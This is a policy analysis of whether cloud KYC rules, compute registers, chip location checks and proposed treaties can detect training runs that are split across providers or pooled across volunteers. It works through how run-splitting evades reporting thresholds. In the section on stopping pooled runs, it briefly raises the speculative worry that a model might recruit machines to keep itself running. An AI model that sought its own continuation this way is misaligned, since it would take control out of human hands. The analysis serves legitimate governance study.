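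Seferis and Fist also argued that nobody knew whether such training would work for large models, because the experiments they cite had stopped at about one billion parameters. This argument is weaker now that INTELLECT-1 has reached ten billion parameters and Covenant-72B has reached 72 billion, but Covenant-72B still used only about 1/250 of the compute in the Larkfield example. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could cross every current compute threshold with scattered hardware. The simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the precise figures for the largest runs.

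A developer with three commercial providers also has an easier task than the organisers of Covenant-72B. It needs only three copies of the model, and dividing a run reduces quality less when there are fewer copies. Its data centres are professionally run and have fast connections. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. It would be unwise to assume that parallel splitting is technically impossible at the frontier.

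Detection is also easiest in this case, though, because each of the three parts of a frontier run is an enormous job, far above the speed limit, and any of the providers could report its part without knowing about the others. The procedure works less well when a run is split into many small parts. Seferis and Fist identify this as a separate danger, because ten jobs of a tenth the size are still conspicuous, but a hundred jobs of a hundredth the size are much less so. In the Larkfield example, a hundredth of the run would be 1.2×10^24 FLOP, only just above the level at which providers would report.

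The other failure Seferis and Fist name is training in which the parts exchange almost no data, because the link between the jobs would disappear from the records. Researchers have trained parts of a model separately and joined them afterwards, but not at a scale comparable to the frontier. Seferis and Fist think governments might have to rely on checks built into the hardware if either development succeeded.

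Heim and colleagues expected the number of providers to be an obstacle. They reasoned that the next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips, and use them all without anyone noticing. This argument is a good one when the run needs 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26. It doesn't apply to a run only slightly over the threshold, such as Larkfield's, for which two providers would be enough. It also becomes weaker as more companies build clusters large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. At least ten companies had one by June 2026.

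Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful overall than Seferis and Fist. They agree that a provider might detect parallel splitting from the amount of data a cluster exchanges and the addresses it communicates with. But they call this "challenging" unless providers share information, and they think developers could probably disguise the regular pattern of the exchanges. In their view, low-communication training has made parallel splitting significantly more feasible, while work on KYC and monitoring is too slow to keep up. They don't say how likely anyone is to try it. Ansari repeats their judgement without new evidence, and adds that frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

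Kryś and colleagues complained of slow progress in July 2025. That complaint is now partly out of date, because several groups have since tested ways to recognise training even when someone tries to hide it. But the US still has no general KYC duty, and without one there are no reports to combine. Seferis and Fist show what a regulator could do with shared records, and Kryś and colleagues disagree with them mostly because they doubt that a regulator will have those records in time.

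### Who could keep the register

Seferis and Fist would accept providers either exchanging reports among themselves or sending them to a central body. They think providers might start exchanging reports voluntarily, before any authority exists.

Because the providers are competitors, US antitrust law might restrict them from exchanging information about their customers directly, as Egan and Heim warned in 2023. They wanted the government to publish guidance on what it would allow, and suggested that Congress could protect the exchange by statute. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That precedent is encouraging, but customers' orders are more sensitive than cyber threats. If Amazon knew how many chips each developer rented from Microsoft, it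 could use the information to set prices or win those customers over.

Egan and Heim also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Larkfield's providers could learn that they all serve Larkfield, but nothing about one another's other customers. They would still need a way to add up Larkfield's compute, and the method would find no match if Larkfield appeared under three different names.

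A government register avoids much of the antitrust problem, because providers would report to an office rather than to each other. The obvious office to run it is the Commerce Department unit that Egan and Heim propose. The register would probably need a new law. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the president's emergency economic powers could support requiring providers to report on foreign customers. For American customers, the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information for particular assessments, but it doesn't set up permanent reporting.

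Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with detection. To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would work when a customer breaks the rules at a single provider. But in a divided run, there may well be no grounds for suspicion until somebody combines the providers' records, so the register needs reports on customers who have done nothing suspicious. Replacing names with identifiers gives these customers limited protection, because anybody who follows the industry could guess who had just rented 50,000 chips. It would be safer to collect only dates, chip-hours and traffic volumes, and to keep the register closed to the providers, several of which develop models themselves.

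No single government could keep a register for the whole world, but the international body that Egan and Heim want could, if enough countries joined. Heim and colleagues suggest reporting each customer to its own government. Among allies, this could also work for divided runs if every provider reported a given customer to the same place, or if the governments shared the reports they received.

Rival governments have little trust in each other. Heim and colleagues mention that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to open more than 42,000 accounts. Each side would suspect the other of using a shared register to track its AI projects. If a developer divided a run equally between a provider in Virginia and one in Inner Mongolia, each government could learn about half of it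 at most.

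## What a customer check misses when many contributors pool their machines

If a developer rents chips from three providers, an official with all three sets of records could still identify it as one customer. A pooled training run may have no such customer, because its organiser may rent hardly any chips and its contributors may own their machines or rent too few chips for a provider to notice.

The table goes through the steps of a KYC scheme in order for five kinds of pooled run. The rows overlap because they classify runs both by where the machines come from and by who, if anyone, is in charge. Pluralis-8B, for example, had a known organiser and probably used a mixture of owned and rented machines.

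| Kind of run | Find the customer | Apply the threshold | Watch the workload | Report | Cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors own their machines | There is no customer | Nobody adds up the use | No provider can | Nobody has the duty | No provider can |
| Contributors rent from a cloud | Yes, each contributor | Each is far below it | Yes, one share at a time | Nothing to report | One contributor at a time |
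| Chips come through a marketplace | The marketplace may know the buyer | Works if one buyer hires them all | Chip owners may see their own share | Only if the rule covers marketplaces | The marketplace can close the account |
| A known company coordinates | Yes, but perhaps not as a large customer | The company can add up the run | The company can | Only if the company has a duty | The company can often stop the run |
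| Nobody coordinates | At most the single contributors | Nobody adds up the run | At most one share at a time | Nobody sees a whole run | Nobody can stop the whole run |

### Finding the customer

Someone who trains on a graphics card at home is not the customer of a compute provider, and neither is a university that lends out its own cluster at weekends. No provider has to identify them, so the scheme fails at its first step. Meta and Google also train on their own chips, but governments at least know that these companies develop AI, while no government has a list of everyone who owns eight powerful chips.

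Contributors who rent machines do have a provider, which can check their names, owners and means of payment. They would have little reason to lie, because renting a server for a month to earn tokens is not illegal. The provider would correctly conclude that each one is a small customer with an ordinary purpose, so the check would not reveal the training run even if it worked as intended.

The network's own records don't show who took part. Lidin and colleagues counted the contributors to Covenant-72B from the Bittensor blockchain, which lists each one under an ID number. The IDs can change hands, so their count of 70 is a minimum.

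A marketplace matches people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them, and may own no chips itself. Gensyn, a start-up that runs one, opened its network in April 2026. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells services to blockchain developers, repeats Gensyn's claim that the network had the capacity of more than 5,000 H100s on its first day. If all of those chips could work on one model at 40% of their peak speed, they would complete 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. That is a big assumption, because chips offered for rent in many places have not yet been organised into a single training run.

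An organiser who hired all its chips through a marketplace would look much like any other large customer, with one account and one running total. But Egan and Heim would require checks from companies that have enough chips for a customer to exceed the threshold. That might not include a marketplace that owns no chips, and it would not include an owner who offers eight. Lawmakers could close this gap by counting the chips a company makes available, whoever owns them. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal took a similar approach to foreign resellers. Counting chips this way works as long as a company runs the marketplace. If a blockchain matches the orders and the buyer pays in tokens, the buyer's account may have no name on it.

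A known company that coordinates a run is easy to identify, though not necessarily from its spending on AI chips. In Pluralis's Agora system, neither the trainers nor the Authorizer need AI chips. Pluralis did need some for the model's first and last stages, but an organiser who left those to contributors as well could direct a very large run from a few cheap servers. A scheme aimed at heavy users of AI chips would then miss the organiser, who is the one customer it needs to identify.

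The organiser of a pooled training run can have better records than any of the contributors' providers. Avraham and colleagues describe a Pluralis database that listed contributors' accounts, each account's machines and the stage each machine served. A separate program regularly recorded which machines were present and how much compute they had contributed. Pluralis therefore had the register and usage figures that KYC proposals expect from a cloud company, though an account with an organiser does not prove a person's legal identity.

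### One thousandth of a run

Suppose 1,000 contributors share equally in a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for models that may pose a systemic risk. Each contributes

10^25 ÷ 1,000 = 10^22 FLOP

One server with eight H100s, running at 40% of their peak speed, can do this in 36 days. Renting it would cost about $35,000 at the price in Heim and Egan's 2023 example. The share is a ten-thousandth of the threshold they supported and a hundredth of the level at which Seferis and Fist would have providers report.

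This is close to what contributors have supplied in practice. Training Covenant-72B took 4.8×10^23 FLOP from at least 70 contributors, an average of at most 7×10^21 each. The 330 outside machines in the Pluralis run averaged less than 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can do in three days.

A regulator could lower the threshold to 10^22. There seems to be no public count of how many cloud customers use that much, so the next table is only an illustration. It starts with ten customers at 10^26, in line with Heim and Egan's count of fewer than a dozen, and assumes that each tenfold cut in the threshold brings in five or ten times as many.

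| Threshold (FLOP) | What a customer would rent to reach it | Approximate rent | Customers, if five times as many | Customers, if ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 48,000 H100s for 60 days | $350 million | 10 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 1,000 H100s for 29 days | $3.5 million | 250 | 1,000 |
| 10^22 | 8 H100s for 36 days | $35,000 | 6,250 | 100,000 |

The world has enough AI compute for even the largest number, 100,000 customers using 10^22 FLOP each. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, which could do about 2×10^29 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak performance. The customers would use half a percent of that.

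Most of these customers would be start-ups, university groups and companies adapting a model to their own documents. Industry's objections carry little weight for a dozen frontier developers, but they would apply in full to these customers. A bank-style review costing $500 to $4,500 would add between 1.4% and 13% to a $35,000 bill, and would take 31 to 210 days, which could be longer than the work itself. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in 2024 when the Commerce Department's proposal was still open, called checking every data-centre customer "massively burdensome". It also pointed out that anyone who wants to avoid the check can see from a published threshold exactly how small to make the pieces.

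Contributors can always split a training run into smaller shares, but doing so increases the total compute required. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that, for methods like DiLoCo, going from 1,000 to 10,000 workers would raise the compute needed for an equally good model by a factor of about 1.6. Each worker's share would therefore shrink about sixfold instead of tenfold. If a regulator lowered the threshold, contributors would need more workers to stay under it than they would without this inefficiency, but they could still do it.

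Legal limits on whole runs have the same problem. The strictest proposal Rahman considers is an international agreement that would monitor training from 10^22 FLOP and ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP. The example run would clearly break the ban. But each provider sees only one share of exactly 10^22 FLOP, and one more contributor would bring every share below the monitoring threshold.

### Recognising the work and reporting it

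A provider could probably tell that a contributor is training a model, since few contributors have any reason to disguise it. It might also notice unusual network traffic. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor to Pluralis-8B could need to exchange between 113 and 186 megabits per second with other machines at busy times. An ordinary fine-tuning job doesn't constantly exchange data with strangers' computers, so this traffic would be a better clue than the job's size.

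But not every pool leaves such a clear pattern. The contributors to Covenant-72B exchanged data only with Cloudflare's storage service and downloaded far more than they uploaded, so their traffic could easily pass for that of a customer fetching training data. In a reinforcement-learning run such as INTELLECT-2, most contributors' providers would correctly classify the work as inference. Ansari also notes that classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across providers.

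Even if every provider reported its share of the example run, the official would have 1,000 reports about 1,000 different people, probably in dozens of countries. Seferis and Fist's procedure, which adds up jobs by customer ID, would identify nobody above the limit. The official would have to connect the reports another way, such as through the addresses with which the machines exchanged data.

Officials can learn about a public run more easily from what it publishes than from customer reports. Pluralis had a website that showed the number of machines, their status and locations, and the progress of the training. An official could have quickly learned more from it than from many accurate customer reports. Reports would be more useful for a pool that admitted people by invitation and published nothing, but officials would also find it hardest to tell which reports belonged to the same pool.

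### Who could be told to stop

If a cloud company closes a contributor's account, the training run loses one member and continues. Pooled systems have to survive such losses anyway, because machines fail and their owners lose interest. In tests with a smaller, one-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in an exchange, and recovered fully once the system removed the failing ones. A provider that cut off a fifth of the contributors in one afternoon would probably set the run back without ending it.

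Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, coined the term "no-off problem" for the difficulty of shutting down a model held by a pool. Long works at Pluralis, so he is describing a danger of a system his own company wants to build. A few people can order the power cut to a data centre, but a pool keeps running until so many members leave at about the same time that the rest can't hold the model, which means nearly everyone has to go. If members earn money from the model, they lose income by leaving, and outsiders have a reason to replace them. Long also raises a more speculative worry, that a model able to influence people might recruit new machines for itself.

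How many contributors must leave to stop a run depends on how the run divides the model. In Covenant-72B, every contributor had a complete copy, so any one of them could have kept the model and looked for new partners. Pluralis-8B split its model into seven stages, and training would have stopped if any one stage had lost all its machines. About a dozen outside machines served each of the five middle stages, alongside four of Pluralis's own. A run that splits the model is therefore easier to stop, at least until someone restores the missing stage from a saved copy.

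If a court had ordered these runs to halt halfway through, Pluralis could have obeyed within minutes by switching off its own machines, because nobody else ran the first and last stages. Its contributors had access to the software but not to the whole model. Covenant AI could have switched off the validator that chose whose work counted, and payments for useful work would have stopped too. But its contributors would still have had the half-trained model, and somebody could have set up another validator. If a run had no coordinator, the court would have to order each contributor to stop, including those in countries where it has no authority.

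Stopping a training run doesn't withdraw what it has already produced. Covenant AI published intermediate versions of its model under a licence that lets anyone use them. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open model on a large scale still requires specialised chips, usually in a data centre, where a government could intervene. They think the problem would be harder if pools also ran the models, and they know of no clear solution.

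Long considers whether someone could stop a dangerous run in an emergency by joining it many times and deliberately sending bad updates. This would be expensive but possible in a network that only spot-checks work and makes cheats forfeit a deposit. It would fail in a network that can easily verify every contribution, and Long thinks the only option left might then be to disrupt the physical communication lines. Stronger defences against cheats therefore also make a pool harder to stop this way. The Covenant-72B run already tested contributions and limited the influence of each one.

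Long still argues that pools would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because everyone could see what data went into a model, power would be less concentrated, and no single person could take the weights and strip out the safeguards. The last benefit requires a model that nobody can extract from the network. Neither of the two large runs of 2026 had one, so this protection is missing so far, but the runs still have organisers who could switch something off.

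### Whether any network now runs without a centre

No training protocol was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025, and no large run since then appears to have changed that. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B both needed an organiser and central services.

A dispute within Bittensor in April 2026 gave some idea of what happens when an organiser leaves. Covenant AI left the network a month after announcing its model. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control over a network that is decentralised only in name, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Among other things, he said that Steeves had suspended Bittensor's token payments to Covenant AI's projects.

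Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend the projects' payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his holdings in the projects, which lowers their payments as anyone else's sale would. He didn't respond to Dare's claim that he controls the three-person group whose signatures are needed to upgrade the network. A government that wanted to stop the payments would have very few people to approach if Dare is right. If Steeves is right, it could not order anyone to stop them, although a large investor could still reduce them by selling.

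The projects survived, but the two accounts of how are hard to reconcile. BlockEden.xyz writes that contributors restarted them from the public code without a central operator, and takes this as evidence that Bittensor is decentralised. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* credits Steeves (Const is his nickname) with rebuilding the training project from scratch four days after Covenant AI left. If TAO Daily's account is accurate, the network outlived its organiser because a well-known person replaced it. Covenant-72B was also already finished, so nobody has yet seen a large run continue after losing its organiser halfway through.

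The contest that replaced pooled training on that project raises a different problem. Dendrite Holdings describes how contestants repeatedly took the best model so far, trained it further and submitted the result. Each contestant works alone, so a provider can see all of that contestant's job. But the model's total compute builds up across a series of people who may never have met. This resembles one developer moving a training run from provider to provider, except that the customer is a different person each time.

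### Whether the gap matters yet

Pools currently use at most about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, so they train models that few regulators would worry about. The start-ups behind them had hoped to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, and Kryś and colleagues estimated that they had raised about $145 million by the middle of that year.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said that fears about hidden training were overstated. They argued that only around a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites, and that a government could track those companies' chip purchases. They were mainly discussing large companies splitting a training run across their own data centres. Their argument applies indirectly to pools,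 because a pool that wanted frontier-scale compute would have to find it outside those companies.

An organiser who needs hundreds of strangers to contribute also has to advertise the run, including what hardware it needs and what contributors will get in return. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* publicly announced the company's first 72-billion-parameter checkpoint while training was still going on. Regulators can learn about such runs from public announcements, which makes secret runs less of a worry, but knowing that a run exists does not give anyone the power to stop it.

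The best reason to regard the gap as unimportant today is that anyone can download capable open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier and strip out their safety training. A criminal who wants a powerful model doesn't need to recruit 1,000 strangers to train a worse one. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by how much risk it adds to what is already available. They think governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences, especially as it could also spread power more widely and let people train models on private data without handing it over.

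That argument depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. If they stopped, Kryś and colleagues expect that pools would become a more important source of models that nobody controls.

A pool could also become more capable without growing. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Seferis and Fist cite, a network no larger than Covenant-72B's could in March 2029 train a model with abilities that would have taken 1.3×10^25 FLOP to reach in March 2026. The pool would be no closer to the frontier, which would also advance, but an ability that is dangerous in absolute terms stays dangerous even if others have better models.

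Pools may also grow. If the largest pooled runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's size, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in the spring of 2027. If they grew fivefold a year, they would pass it in early 2028. Epoch AI doubts that pools will catch up with the frontier this decade, but concludes that they limit which models governments can regulate through large data centres. A pool could therefore exceed a legal threshold years before it rivals OpenAI, if it ever does.

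Better methods would help decentralised training, and the companies with the largest data centres are funding some of them. Google DeepMind (2026) presents Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to use idle chips in any location over internet-speed connections. Toth and Oprisa openly intend BlockTrain to have a political effect. They write that decentralised training "directly" attacks the concentration of compute, on which compute governance relies. Whether or not BlockTrain succeeds, some developers evidently regard the loss of this control point as a benefit.

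Stricter rules would give developers a new reason to use these methods. Rahman thinks the extra cost of scattered training currently deters developers, but that they might accept it if regulation got in their way. Hyperdimensional makes a similar point about Chinese developers, who already face export controls. The November 2026 rule counts "linked data centers" together, but it is unclear whether that term would cover hundreds of independent contributors who each lend a few chips to a run organised in Shenzhen.

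People who think closing the gap can wait should change their minds if a pooled training run passes 10^25 FLOP, a pool matches the best open-weight models, or an anonymous organiser attracts thousands of chips. Their case would also be weaker if developers stopped releasing open-weight models, even if pools made no progress. Heim and Pilz's argument would also be weaker if reinforcement learning came to dominate training, because it needs less communication between sites, as Transformer notes.

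Those who are more worried would have reason to worry somewhat less if another two years passed without a much larger run, if more developers followed Prime Intellect, which returned to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, or if an order to an organiser to stop actually ended a run. The runs so far are poor evidence about evasion because the United States has no general KYC duty for compute, so American developers have no such duty to escape by joining a pool.

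## Other places to apply a check

No cloud company sees the whole of a pooled training run, but the organiser knows roughly how much compute it has used, the owners of the chips know where they are, and somebody may eventually publish or sell the model. Lawmakers could place a duty on any of these people. A few such duties already exist, and Congress may add another within days. The strictest proposal would monitor every AI cluster faster than two standard H100 servers in every country that joined.

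### Organisers and marketplaces

The organiser of a training run is the obvious substitute for a cloud provider. It could add up the run's total compute, tell the government when that total approaches a threshold, and stop the run if a court ordered it to. Pluralis and Covenant AI could probably have met such a duty with little extra work, since both already tracked contributions and ran services their training depended on.

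If the duty depended on the size of the whole run, it would exempt nearly everyone else. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered no pooled run so far, and a group of students with ten gaming cards would never come near it. The organiser wouldn't have to identify its contributors, because the government mainly needs to know that the run exists, how big it is and who is in charge. Contributors' names would help enforce sanctions, but collecting them from hundreds of volunteers would raise most of the same privacy complaints as cloud KYC.

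A company that trained a model above the threshold on other people's machines would probably count as its developer under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. Who counts as the developer is less obvious if one group wrote the software, another ran the validator and the contributors held the weights.

Financial regulators have faced a similar question with cryptocurrency services that run on a blockchain without a company as intermediary. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, advised governments in 2021 not to rely on the label "decentralised". Under its guidance, the rules don't apply to the software itself, but a person who keeps control or sufficient influence over the service may have to check customers, as an exchange does. If nobody has such control or influence, governments can monitor the risks and perhaps require a regulated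 company to take part. FinCEN's 2019 guidance likewise distinguishes people who operate such a service from people who only write its software.

The case of Tornado Cash, a service that mixed users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, shows how far this approach reaches. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, but in November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to block the core programs, because nobody owned them or could change them. Prosecutors had more success against one of the developers, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on two other charges.

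A similar test for training runs would easily cover Pluralis, and probably Covenant AI. Whether it covered the wider Bittensor network would depend on whether one man still controls the network, which its founders and Covenant AI dispute. A run that really had no coordinator would not be covered, just as the Tornado Cash programs were not.

If the duty falls on whoever controls a run, organisers also have a reason to give control away. An organiser could escape the duty by handing its validator to strangers, which would leave no single party able to stop the run. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by holding whoever launches a large run responsible until it ends. They would have to define "launching" narrowly to avoid covering researchers who only publish training software.

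Marketplaces for computing power are easier to check when a company runs them, because the company can keep a running total of what each buyer rents. No US rule requires this. Checking only large buyers would not affect people who rent out a spare graphics card.

### Registers of chips and checks on their location

Neither duty helps with an unknown group of people who use their own machines. To cover that case, a government would need to know who has the chips. In a chip registry, owners report which chips they hold and when they sell or scrap any. Rahman considers a registry especially useful against decentralised training, which wastes some of its compute and so needs more chips than training on a normal cluster.

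Owners can lie, so several proposals add a technical check. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank on AI policy, defines location verification as a secure way to confirm that an asset is where its owner reports it to be. In the "ping-based" version, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

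greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 6 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make a signal arrive early. The drawback, according to the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, is that regulators would need trusted servers fairly close to all the chips they want to check.

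The reply also has to come from the right chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the secret key. They propose recognising each chip by small quirks in its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

Location checks were designed to catch smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. But a chip's location doesn't identify the person using it. If a cloud company's chips are in Malaysia, as their papers state, they will pass every location check even when Chinese customers use them remotely. Chips in a decentralised training pool will also pass if the members all keep their own chips at home.

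A registry covers such a pool only if it includes the types of chip the pool uses. One limited to data-centre chips would have included the servers used for Covenant-72B but only about a fifth of the outside machines in the Pluralis run. Extending it to gaming cards would mean keeping a list of private citizens' computers, and recording where each card is would mean recording its owner's home address.

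Chips could also count their own operations. Ansari describes three designs for such a meter. One scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, another puts a supervising processor beside it in a sealed case, and the cheapest reuses counters that the H100 already has. Ten thousand security blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use half a percent of an H100's transistors. Ansari argues that a meter needn't be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, which is the standard for nuclear inspections. No finished design exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the meter. If work began now, that would mean mid-2032 at the earliest.

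Even with a perfect meter on every chip, a training run pooled across many owners would be hard to detect. If 1,000 people each contributed eight H100s, someone would still have to work out that the 8,000 readings came from the same run.

### The state of US legislation

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. It is now part of the annual defence bill. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and it includes new duties for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). As of 9 December the bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it that week. Its prospects are good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US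 Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The department's November rule regulates remote access only indirectly, by controlling which chips foreign data centres may receive.

Earlier versions show what tracking might involve, although negotiators may have changed the details. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepts periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certifications by an American company that controls the chips, ping-based checks, or other mechanisms that the Commerce Department approves. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year to impose the requirement. According to PolicyRisk, a site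 that summarises bills, the House bill would also let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user. This registry would cover only exported chips, so it might include a contributor in Finland but wouldn't include one in Ohio.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits are only "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out before the inspector arrives, which is why such inspections normally come at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The department could address it by choosing random audit dates, which the quoted wording doesn't rule out.

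Industry has mostly argued about feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, remembers Nvidia's own staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this." He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. But Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) had already reported that the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip is in. The basic technology therefore seems feasible, but it's unclear how well it works when the owner doesn't want to be found.

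Nvidia has also insisted on "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids such things, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a geographical lock. It wouldn't stop a manufacturer from adding one or a later Congress from demanding one. The worry has some basis, since IAPS lists remotely locking chips in restricted places as a possible future use of location data.

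A later law might check how chips are used rather than where they are. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version of the bill would require the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify a chip's workload, and these could later become compulsory.

### Registering clusters of sixteen chips

Another option is to lower the limit until almost no useful cluster falls below it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose this as part of a treaty led by the United States and China. MIRI wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans because it expects such AI to escape human control.

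The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but five years to reach 10^24, so a single unmonitored cluster couldn't break the ban in a reasonable time. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and intelligence work. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until better on-chip mechanisms made some visits unnecessary.

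| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | The run under the treaty | The machines under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1×10^22 | Needs approval | A typical contributor's machine is far below the limit |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10^23 | Needs approval | One server with eight B200s is about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the limit |
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model | 2.5×10^24 | Banned | Monitored facility |

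The limit therefore works well against pools of data-centre servers, whether bought or rented, but poorly against pools of gaming cards. A pool of gaming cards would need an enormous number of members to train anything large.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such a treaty the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They also concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist and that better training methods could undermine it.

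Rahman, who also works at MIRI, examined that last possibility and found that training above current compute thresholds appears feasible, at higher cost, on sites too small for any proposed registration limit to cover. Rahman proposes making this harder by having the treaty count memory as well as speed. A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, and some chips have far more memory than others of similar total speed. A cluster would need registering if it exceeded either the total speed of 16 H100s or their total memory, which is 1,280 GB of the fast memory used in AI chips. Rahman estimates that the change would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about half. The extra sites would also require more staff and purchases, which somebody might notice.

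A current server with eight B200s, at 192 GB each, has 1,536 GB of memory, so a university department that buys one would exceed both limits. Rahman expects the memory limit to affect few bystanders, but bases this on an older standard server with eight H100s, which has only 640 GB.

The study also rates six possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Effect against private developers | Effect against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
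|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tried the measures against a real evader. The judgements also assume a single well-funded developer hiding from the law. An open pool that advertises for members is a different problem because it isn't hiding. The "low" burden of a registry is plausible for data-centre chips but doubtful for gaming cards.

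Rahman gives several reasons why the figures for the largest runs are uncertain. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies trained in parallel. The formula that converts a loss of quality into wasted compute also comes from smaller runs, and could err in either direction. Some assumptions favour the evader, such as plentiful fresh training data and up to two years to finish. Rahman still considers the general finding robust, which seems fair. The study gives good reason not to rely on a size limit alone, but it is weak evidence of how good an evader's model would be.

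### Insiders, inspectors and money

An evader with hundreds of sites needs people to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report the operation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls. Rahman reports that the Senate has passed it, but it doesn't appear to be law yet, and it wouldn't cover unauthorised training. Rewards need no new hardware and place almost no burden on bystanders, apart from the occasional false accusation.

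Rewards for informers work much better against a company that secretly splits a training run than against a pool of participants. A public pool has no secret to reveal. Members of a private pool know something worth reporting, but a reward paid out of a fine requires someone to fine. If a thousand volunteers took part with no company behind them, the government would have to pay informers from its own budget. It would also need a law that the volunteers had broken, and no such law exists at present.

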